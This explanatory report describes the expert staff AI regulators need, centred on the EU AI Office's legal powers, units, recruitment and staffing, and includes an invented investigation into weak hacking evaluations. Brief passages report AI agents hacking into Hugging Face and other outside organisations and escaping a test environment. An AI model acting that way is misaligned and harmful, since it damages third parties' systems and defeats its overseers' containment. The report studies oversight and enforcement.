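# Expert staff at AI regulators: machine learning, evaluation, security and copyright

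## What AI regulators receive and must judge

Expert staff at AI regulators are the engineers, model evaluators, security specialists and lawyers who read what AI developers tell public authorities and decide how far to believe it. The European Union and some American states now require developers to report the dangers of their models, serious incidents and other matters such as training data. The developers write these documents themselves, about systems that few outsiders can inspect. Regulators therefore need staff who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one.

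The EU has gone furthest in turning such documents into legal duties. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models behind products such as ChatGPT through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. Developers of the models the Commission supervises have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to its help site for the Act.

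### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the products that companies build on them. The legal definition, reproduced in *Article 55* of an unofficial edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into many other systems. Large language models are the obvious example. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The company that develops a model and places it on the market is its provider, whatever its nationality. A firm in California falls under the Act once it offers its model in the Union, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its guide to the rules. A firm that adapts another company's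 model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Providers have heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most powerful capabilities that can spread at scale through products built on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The provider must then notify the European Commission under the procedure in *Chapter V*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission can also designate a model that has not met this test. The criteria it lists include the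 results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the tools the model can access.

The technical work starts before any safety report arrives. Staff have to check a provider's estimate of the computing power used to train its model. They also have to argue, perhaps against the provider's lawyers, that a model trained with less computing power is just as capable as one trained with more.

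### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but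 they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

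Much of the law here relies on terms like "adequate", "sufficiently detailed" and "state of the art", without numerical thresholds. A lawyer can say what "adequate" has meant in earlier cases, but a security engineer has to judge whether a given defence would stop a well-funded thief from taking the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and the answer may be different next year. The Act provides for European technical standards that would settle some of these questions, and a provider that complied with them would be legally presumed to meet the duties they cover.

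Until such standards exist, providers may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI (listed there as X) signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed any of the chapters.

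Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, states that codes of this kind do not create a presumption of conformity, so a reviewer must still check whether a provider that has signed the Code complies. A company outside the Code has to show that it complies by other adequate means, and under the Commission's guidelines such companies can expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Its file is presumably harder to judge as well, because when a provider invents its own method, the reviewer has to work out what is missing without the Code as a guide to what the file should contain.

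### The documents

Regulators get most of their information from five kinds of document, which reach them by different routes. The provider keeps the technical documentation until an authority asks for it. The training data summary is public, so journalists and rightsholders can read it at the same time as the AI Office. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy but not to file it, so the Office may have to ask for that too. Providers must report serious incidents without being asked, but whether a report arrives depends on the provider noticing the incident and classing it as serious.

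A signatory of the safety and security chapter uses the Model Report to tell the AI Office about the risks of a particular model. The report describes the model and its behavior, explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable, and sets out the risk analysis, tests and safeguards behind that conclusion. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. Of the five documents, it is the closest to an argument, and its conclusion can be wrong even when every figure is correct. For example, a provider may truthfully report that its model failed a test of hacking skill, but the result may still reveal little about the model's ability if the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing power. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a reader who has never done it is unlikely to notice when it was weak.

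| Document | What the provider claims | What a reviewer must ask | Expertise the question needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | This is how we built and tested the model. | Do the stated design, data, computing power and test results fit together? | Machine-learning engineering, above all experience of large training runs |
| Model Report | We have identified the systemic risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. | Would these tests have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one, and do the safeguards hold against a determined user? | Model evaluation, statistics, and knowledge of the hazard itself, such as biology or hacking |
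| Serious incident report | This is what happened and why, and this measure corrects it. | Do the logs support the stated cause, and can the same failure happen again? | Security engineering and digital forensics |
| Copyright policy | We find and respect opt-outs. | Does the data collection follow the policy in practice, including for data that others gathered? | Copyright law together with knowledge of web crawlers |
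| Training data summary | This is a sufficiently detailed account of what we trained on. | Does a broad category hide a large or contested source? | Data engineering and copyright law |

A reviewer can answer few of these questions from the submitted document alone. A copyright policy can show that a company intends to respect opt-outs, but only the crawler's settings and records show whether it did. For the incident row, Soares recounts a real case from July 2026, in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

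Regulators also receive documents from parties other than the model's provider. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model may complain to the European Commission that the provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened for this purpose two days before enforcement began. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send a formal alert about a systemic risk. Staff can compare these complaints and alerts with the provider's own account.

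### From a question to a fine

Most contact between the AI Office and providers so far has been informal. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice, and plans to use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. The provider typically brings the engineers who trained the model, so the officials in these dialogues need enough technical expertise to follow what the engineers say and assess it.

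The European Commission's first formal power, under *Article 91* of the AI Act, is to request information. It may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or anything else it needs to assess compliance. It may also request information on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel justifies its need. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

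Staff need technical knowledge to meet the duty to specify what information they want. A provider may answer a request for "evaluation results" with a table of scores. To get the transcripts of the test runs, the computing budget and the settings of the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions during a test), the person drafting the request has to know that these things exist and what engineers call them. Staff also need this knowledge to judge the answer, because a provider can be fined for misleading information only if somebody notices that it is misleading.

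The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A separate regulation of July 2026 extends the access it can demand to the model weights.

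Besides running tests, staff at this stage must choose a level of access that fits the question, since an interface that returns only finished answers will not show how a model behaves with its safeguards removed. They must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the provider did, or they will learn nothing from a reassuring result. They must also protect what they receive. Even when outsiders run the evaluation, somebody inside the Office has to define the task and judge the work.

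The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out corrective measures. The Commission may request a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter concerns the representatives of providers based outside the EU), to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first of these measures does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission may request mitigation where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Read literally, this means the Commission cannot demand better safeguards against a systemic risk on the basis of a bad Model Report alone, because it needs an evaluation first. If that reading is right, people who can test models are a legal precondition for one of the Commission's most useful powers, and a shortage of them would prevent the Commission from using it.

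The Commission can avoid this condition by restricting or recalling the model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", but that is a drastic remedy for a fixable fault. A provider may also offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. Christoph likens this to EU competition law, where companies often offer remedies to end a case without a finding against them. An engineer would still have to judge whether a promised filter would actually reduce the risk.

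Fines back all of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but this does not match the text of Article 101. The article applies the same maximum to a breach of the rules, a bad answer to a request, a refusal of access and a failure to carry out a measure. In each case the Commission must show intent or negligence.

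Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to answer in writing. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the Commission's file under confidentiality terms, though not its internal documents. The EU's Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The findings must therefore withstand scrutiny by specialists the provider has hired to find flaws in them. For this work, the Commission needs engineers who can document how they reached their conclusions about a model and lawyers who can tell which of the engineers' caveats matter.

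Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a sequence designed to escalate, which is a fair account of how an unhurried case would go. But the law does not require the Commission to follow that sequence. It can fine a company over a single misleading answer. Where serious damage threatens, it can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement. These measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market. An urgent case like this would leave little time to find an expert.

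### Regulators, institutes and auditors

Regulators, evaluation institutes and auditors do different jobs, though people often call them all "evaluators". A regulator can demand documents, order changes and punish refusal. An evaluation institute tests models and publishes or shares what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is a government body that examines frontier models (the most capable at a given time) by agreement with their developers, and it cannot fine those developers. An auditor checks a company's work against a set of criteria for a fee, usually paid by that company.

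Article 92 lets the AI Office run tests itself, so it can do an institute's work as well as a regulator's. Researchers at an institute can publish a result with its uncertainties and leave others to act on it, but a regulator's staff must also decide whether the result is strong enough to support an order.

Elsewhere in the Act, certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric identification systems, can need an assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. Recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus describes how the EU controls the competence of these bodies. An authority must designate each body, which may then assess only the types of system its designation covers. Articles 53 and 55 contain no equivalent for general-purpose models. No auditor has to certify a frontier model before its release, so the regulator's own staff may be the first outsiders with authority to examine the provider's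 claims.

### What the law requires of the staff

The European Commission's *Article 70*, paragraph 3, requires member states to give their national authorities under the Act enough "permanently available" staff with deep knowledge of AI and data technology, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, as well as knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. Member states must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, including whether these are adequate.

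The Act required far less of the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 64*, in the wording before the July 2026 amendments, has only two sentences. The Commission must use the Office to develop "Union expertise and capabilities" in AI, and member states must help the Office with its tasks. The article lists no fields of expertise and requires no minimum number of permanent staff and no yearly review. Future of Life Institute's *Article 64* still had the same wording in September 2026, but an unofficial edition can lag behind an amendment, so the contrast is certain only for the earlier wording.

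The authorities with a detailed duty to employ experts cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Only the Commission can, and its instruction on expertise was vaguer. *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (Ludvigsen, 2025) criticises the laws behind the EU's cybersecurity agency and the US Federal Trade Commission for not setting requirements for the professions and skills of their staff, and offers Article 70(3) as the solution. The original Article 64 left the same gap for the AI Office. Copying the list from Article 70(3) would not have been enough, because it mentions neither copyright nor the testing of frontier models, and the AI Office needs expertise in both.

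In 2026, EU legislators took up the problem in Recital 29 of the Digital Omnibus, which states that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, including "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself, and this one is expressly subject to the EU's budget procedure.

It is unclear how much a binding list achieves. The same regulation postpones the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. One stated reason is that member states were late in setting up the authorities whose expertise Article 70(3) specifies.

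## How the EU AI Office divides enforcement work

The AI Office is a directorate inside DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it under that department's annual management plan. The Office investigates possible infringements, collects complaints, evaluates models and helps prepare the resulting decisions, but the Commission takes them. The Office's staff therefore have to convince senior people who will usually know less about AI than they do.

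### Six units and two advisers

Two of the Office's six units enforce the AI Act. Unit A2 (Regulation and Compliance) works with member states to apply the Act uniformly, and contributes to investigations and sanctions. Unit A3 (AI Safety) identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models and works on ways to test for and reduce them. These descriptions date from the Commission's May 2024 announcement, reproduced in *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain.

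The division of work between the two units is unclear. *European Union, AI Office*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the safety unit enforces the Act's whole section on general-purpose models, which would include the rules on copyright and training data. The Commission also recruits for both units from one pool. Most likely, A3 judges in practice whether a model or a safety test is bad enough to act on, and A2 makes sure the action is lawful.

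Beyond general-purpose models, the Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Since 2 December 2026, the Office and national authorities have shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes. If this work falls to A2, as the unit's name suggests, its lawyers may have to handle both "nudification" apps and frontier models, which require very different evidence.

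Matthieu Delescluse, a career official, heads A3. Bertuzzi (2025) reported his appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, reports that he has worked on telecoms policy and technology funding and holds a doctorate in neuroscience, but has no direct experience of AI safety. The unit therefore has to rely on its specialists for technical judgement. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that early hires came from Oxford, Google and the UK AI Security Institute.

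The Office also has two advisers outside the units, one for science and one for international affairs. The head of the Office acts on guidance from both, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*. According to the advertisement for the scientific post, quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI, with a particular focus on testing models together with the safety unit. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced Abate's appointment to the post. He is a professor of verification and control, a field that uses mathematics to establish whether a system will behave as its specification requires. Tests of large language models rarely offer such certainty, so he may be most useful in challenging conclusions that a test result cannot support.

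The adviser for international affairs is less directly involved in enforcement. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) notes that the Office represents the Commission in bodies such as the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes. Many of the companies the Office supervises are American or Chinese.

Other EU bodies provide some technical help. The 2024 Decision names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission body, as a partner for evaluating and testing general-purpose models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT and a separate cybersecurity unit there, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

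### Promotion and enforcement in one directorate

The other four units mainly promote AI. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme that encourages companies to develop generative models and build them into products. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination encourages businesses to adopt AI and supports "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to computing power. AI for Societal Good runs international projects on subjects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to VPH Institute's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024). The Commission later added a sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Sciences, which the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists with the others.

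The Commission combined these tasks on purpose. The 2024 Decision cites a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks, and instructs the Office both to enforce the Act and to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. On the promotional side, the Commission invests more than €1 billion a year in AI research and innovation, according to *The European AI Office*, an article on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu.

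Politicians have defended the Office's double role. Brussels Signal's *New bureaucratic office will boost EU AI sector EC claims* (2024) quoted Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, as saying the Office would foster an AI ecosystem that was "innovative, competitive and respectful of EU rules and values". In *The EU AI Office must back competitiveness* (2025), Doherty, an Irish member of the European Parliament, argued that the Office must support businesses while it enforces the Act, because a slow and bureaucratic Office would strangle the companies Europe wants to create.

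Another argument for keeping the tasks together is that officials who fund research and watch the market know which techniques are new and which researchers understand them. An enforcement team in the same office can use that knowledge, for instance to find someone who can explain an unfamiliar training method.

Direct criticism of the arrangement is harder to find. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* summarises a letter, led by the consumer group BEUC, calling for independent national authorities. The signatories wanted impartial oversight, and their demand concerned the member states, but the same reasoning could apply to the AI Office.

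The double role nevertheless creates a conflict of interest. A3 might want to restrict a model on which dozens of European start-ups have built products, some of them with support from another unit in the same directorate. Both units answer to the same head, who has been told to achieve both aims. The resulting pressure is more likely to affect choices that leave little trace, such as whether to open a case or how long to continue an informal dialogue, than to distort a test result. Separate units offer some protection but do not remove the conflict, and neither would moving the engineers to another building if the Commission kept the final decision.

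### The four profiles in the 2026 call

In July 2026 the European Commission opened a call for contract agents to join A2 and A3 in 2027. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026, Call CNECT RL AI/2026) divides the work among technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

Technology specialists develop benchmarks and methods for evaluating models, carry out the evaluations and investigate possible infringements, sometimes jointly with member states. They also follow the market and talk to companies and scientists. The Commission wants people who can explain complex technical ideas clearly, and treats experience of regulation, auditing or law as an advantage.

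Legal officers monitor compliance and investigate infringements. They may also work on guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation, so the same lawyer could help write a rule and later apply it. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a separate vacancy notice for a legal officer in A2, adds the duty of advising on procedure and on the substance of the Act, and requires discretion with confidential information.

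Operations specialists sort incoming messages, track what each provider has told the Office, prepare briefings and arrange contracts. They also flag missed deadlines and inconsistencies, which can matter a great deal when supervision lasts a long time. For example, if a company tells one official in January that it has finished a test and tells another in March that the test is about to begin, the specialist keeping the record may be the first to notice.

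Paralegals do legal research, manage case files and deadlines, and collect and organise evidence before the lawyers and engineers examine it in depth.

A legal officer needs at least two years of relevant experience with a master's degree in law, or three with a bachelor's, including hands-on work in compliance monitoring, audits or investigations. A paralegal also needs two years of experience. For technology specialists, the Commission lists skills but sets no minimum number of years. A young researcher who has trained large models but never worked for a public authority could therefore qualify, but would have to learn from the lawyers what counts as evidence.

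### Ten kinds of technical specialist

The Commission divides technology specialists into ten sub-profiles and also invites people with a mix of these skills to apply. The call describes each group's skills but not its tasks in an investigation, so the tasks in the right-hand column below are inferred from the skills.

| Sub-profile | Skills in the call | Likely task on a case |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Language models, AI agents, large-scale training | Check whether the provider's account of how it trained the model is plausible |
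| AI software engineering | Complex AI systems, frameworks, running models in practice | Build the Office's test harness and work out from source code how a safeguard operates |
| Sociotechnical research | Experiments, surveys, analysis of risks to society | Measure whether a model changes what people believe or do |
| AI security | Protection of model weights, security audits, attack testing | Judge whether an intruder could steal the weights, and protect any model the Office obtains |
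| AI safety | Model evaluations, interpretability, jailbreaking, risk management | Decide whether the provider's tests could have revealed a dangerous ability |
| Technical project management | Coordination of complex, multidisciplinary projects | Fit the tests into the legal timetable |
| AI audit and compliance | Audits, gap analysis, plans for corrective action | Compare the provider's promises with its records |
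| Risk areas | Loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; manipulation | Estimate how far a given ability would help a real attacker |
| AI infrastructure | Chips, data centres, hardware supply chains | Check how much computing power the provider used |
| Strategic foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, scenarios, economics, analysis of incentives | Estimate how widely a model will spread and how soon its abilities may become dangerous |

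Infrastructure specialists can check whether a model's training passed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A reviewer can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed the company achieved, and the training time in seconds. In a hypothetical 90-day run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total at 40% of maximum speed is about 3.1 × 10²⁵, or about three times the threshold. If the provider reports only 10%, the total falls to about 7.8 × 10²⁴ and the presumption no longer applies. Someone who has run a large cluster can tell whether 10% is credible and which logs to check.

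Sociotechnical researchers assess harms that automatic tests cannot easily score. To find out whether a chatbot manipulates its users, they may have to let some people talk to it, give others a neutral text, and compare how the two groups' opinions change. If the volunteers know what the researchers are looking for, or if the researchers measure opinions only minutes after the conversation, a provider can reasonably dispute whether the finding applies to ordinary use.

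Forecasters do part of their work before a case begins. The Office cannot examine every provider equally closely, and the call lists "game-theoretic modeling of regulatory and competitive dynamics" among the forecasters' skills. For example, a forecaster might ask which companies have most to gain from cutting a test short when a rival is about to release a model. Forecasts can help the Office choose where to look first, but they are weak evidence against any particular company.

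Auditors use records to check whether a provider ran the test it had promised, on the version it released, and whether anyone acted on the result. A safety specialist might ask whether the test was good enough. The auditors' work continues after a finding, because someone has to check that the provider's corrective plan closes the gap and that the provider carries it out.

None of the ten sub-profiles mentions copyright. The legal profile requires experience in EU digital legislation, competition law or product safety law, and its desirable extras include data protection and cybersecurity law. A copyright lawyer could still qualify, since the list of extras ends with any other field relevant to the Act. But the Commission could fill every post without hiring one, and would then have to rely on existing staff, another department or outside experts. The call does not mention digital forensics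 either, although investigators need it to test a provider's account of an incident. Some security specialists will have that skill, but the Office would have to ask about it at interview.

### The case team

The Commission plans to bring these professions together in case teams of technical, legal and operational staff, each assigned to one investigation. The call doesn't specify how large a team will be or who will lead it. This arrangement lets the Office change the mix of skills from case to case. For example, an investigation into stolen weights might need two security engineers and no sociotechnical researcher.

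Other parts of the Commission have more experience enforcing digital law than the AI Office. As Christoph points out, the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could draw on years of competition cases and a larger staff. The AI Office can borrow that team's procedures, but it has to develop its own practices for running tests whose results may be used in court.

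A dispute from October 2026 shows why the professions cannot simply work one after the other. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers hold that the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

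Lawyers have to decide whether that view is right. Applying it requires engineers to establish which model was running, whether customers could already use that version, how the agent got out and whose systems it reached. Before the engineers spend weeks reconstructing the incident, they need the lawyers to tell them which of these facts matter. Even a technically interesting gap in the containment software may make no difference to whether the Act applies.

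### An invented case, from suspicion to preliminary findings

The company, model and results in this example are fictional, but the division of tasks follows the profiles in the call. Varga, a provider that has signed the Code of Practice, sells a model with systemic risk. According to its Model Report, the model tried to break into a simulated company network 40 times and failed each time.

The first suspicion arises when an employee of Varga writes to the Office through the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission launched the tool shortly before enforcement began. The employee claims that the company stopped each published test after 50 actions, but that the model sometimes succeeded in an internal test that allowed 500. An operations specialist logs the message, finds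 the Model Report and notes that it does not state a limit on the number of actions. A paralegal opens a file and restricts access to the employee's name.

**Deciding whether there is a case.** A safety specialist explains that 50 actions may be too few for an attack that involves searching a network, stealing a password and trying several routes. A specialist in hacking risks confirms that the simulated network resembles a real one closely enough for the result to matter. The legal officer connects the problem to Article 55, which requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. She also sees a weakness in the case, because the failure to mention the limit might be careless reporting and the Office does not yet know whether the limit changed the result.

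The team decides to send a formal request for information. If it asked only for the 500-action test, Varga could probably guess who had contacted the Office, so the engineers draft a wider request for every hacking evaluation from the three months before release, with complete transcripts and harness settings. The legal officer must state the purpose of the request, so she needs the engineers to explain in writing how each item is relevant to the suspected breach. She removes any item whose relevance they cannot explain.

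She also has to choose the form of the request. For the AI systems that the Office supervises directly, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq. If the request is made by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The distinction may matter for general-purpose models too, since the first real requests to their providers were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The operations specialist tracks the deadline and directs Varga's questions to the right colleague.

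Varga answers the request with thousands of pages but leaves out the internal test. A paralegal sorts the files, and the engineers find that in 11 of the 40 published attempts the model was still making progress when the harness stopped it. An auditor compares the test dates with the computing records Varga supplied and finds a large hacking evaluation that has no transcripts. The incomplete answer may be a second infringement. To pursue it, the legal officer needs the engineers to confirm that the missing run falls within the wording of the request and was not, for example, ordinary maintenance.

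The legal officer explains why the documents are insufficient and prepares the consultation of the AI Board that must come before an evaluation. The engineers specify the access they need, including a version of the model without its usual refusals. A software engineer builds the test harness, a security specialist isolates the test network, and the project manager sets a date that leaves time for a second run. With a limit of 500 actions, the model breaks into the test network in 9 of 40 attempts.

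The engineers then try to disprove their own result by checking whether their instructions gave the model a hint and whether they tested the same version Varga evaluated. If Varga has updated the model since, the finding may show a present danger without showing that the original test was inadequate. The legal officer needs to know whether the finding supports a claim about the present danger or about the original test, because the remedies differ.

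**Judging the breach.** The legal officer asks whether a competent tester would have allowed 500 actions on the date of Varga's test. The engineers cannot rely on what they know today, so they collect evaluations published before that date and find that several testers had already used limits that long. The team also interviews two of Varga's engineers, since the Commission reserves the right to question company staff during an investigation. A technology specialist writes most of the questions, and the legal officer keeps them within the purpose of the inquiry. One of the engineers confirms that managers saw the internal result before release, which is directly relevant because a fine requires intent or negligence.

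The legal officer drafts the alleged breaches for the preliminary findings, and the engineers write the technical explanation supporting them. In an early draft she writes that the model "can break into company networks". The engineers object because they tested only one simulated network with no defenders watching it, so she limits the sentence to that setting. They want to include a page of doubts about the harness. She asks which ones could change the conclusion, and they keep two. The paralegal separates the evidence from the team's internal notes, removes details that could identify the whistleblower, and prepares the file for Varga's lawyers and experts. The head of the Office can ask the scientific adviser for a second opinion before the Commission sends the findings to Varga, which can then reply.

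## Recruiting specialists for the EU AI Office

An investigation like the one into Varga would occupy people from almost every profession in the two enforcement units, A2 and A3, for months. The units together employed only 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. The same people also have to supervise every provider of general-purpose models on the EU market and some of the products built on those models.

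### Counting the staff

Published figures for the Office's size range from 36 people to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. The highest figures cover all six units, including those that fund research and promote AI. The European Commission's web page on the Office gives more than 125, the same figure Transformer reported in September 2025. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. If 71 of them work in A2 and A3, about half the staff do something other than enforce the Act.

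The lowest figures count only the safety unit, A3. Virkkunen put its staff at over 40. A few days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal, drawing on Politico, gave 37. In late September the New York Times gave about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). None of the sources explains the difference. Virkkunen may have included support staff or people on loan from national governments, or some staff may have left between her reply and the summer. A gap of about four people hardly affects the debate about the Office, but treating the safety unit as the whole enforcement staff is a serious mistake. Subtracting 37 from 71 leaves about 34 people in A2.

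McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, a report for the Associated Press, wrote that the EU was expanding the Office "with an additional 38 people". This figure probably refers either to the existing safety unit, which is about that size, or to the roughly 40 contract posts that, according to Politis, the Commission expects to open in A2 and A3 during 2027. Adding it to the 71 therefore risks counting the same people twice, or counting people the Commission has not hired.

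The contract posts in the July call are only planned, because their funding has to come from the EU budget. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027.

The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission announced. It was supposed to open in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months later it had about 85, and only around 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. In September 2025 the Office told Transformer that it would recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" came months after that deadline,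 so the Office seems to have reached its planned opening size roughly two years late.

### Two senior vacancies

The Office also opened without a lead scientific adviser or a head of its safety unit, A3. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Office, stood in as head of A3 until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse. Bertuzzi reported the choice in December 2025, and according to tportal he was appointed in January 2026. A3 had no head of its own for about 18 months, during which experts drafted the Code of Practice and the rules on general-purpose models began to apply.

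The scientific adviser post took longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and a year later the Office still had no adviser. Alessandro Abate's appointment became public about a year and a half after applications closed, around the time enforcement began.

The think tank researchers Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, had warned about both vacancies when the Office was little more than 100 days old. They feared that the Commission would pick its adviser from among its own officials. They expected the adviser to strongly influence whom the Office hired, and believed good researchers would be hard to attract without a well-qualified scientist in charge. They thought it very unlikely that any EU institution already employed such a person. The American AI Safety Institute, by comparison, had recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known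 AI safety researcher, within about three months.

The Commission eventually did half of what they wanted, since Abate came from Oxford but Delescluse had spent much of his career in the Commission. An experienced official may well be better than a scientist at getting posts approved and filled, which is a large part of running a new unit. It is also hard to show that the vacancies kept specialists away, because the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer, while both posts were empty. The delay probably harmed decisions about priorities and methods more than it harmed recruitment, because nobody with scientific authority was there to make them.

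### Extra work under the Digital Omnibus

While the Office was still filling its original posts, the Digital Omnibus made it responsible for supervising certain AI systems in addition to its work on models. Staff who assess OpenAI's models must now also supervise ChatGPT as a product.

Some of this work began in August 2026, when rules took effect requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine and companies to label deepfakes. Systems that were already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to meet the labelling rules. More work will follow in December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply. If a model provider then uses its own model to build and sell software for choosing job applicants, the AI Office will have to check that software.

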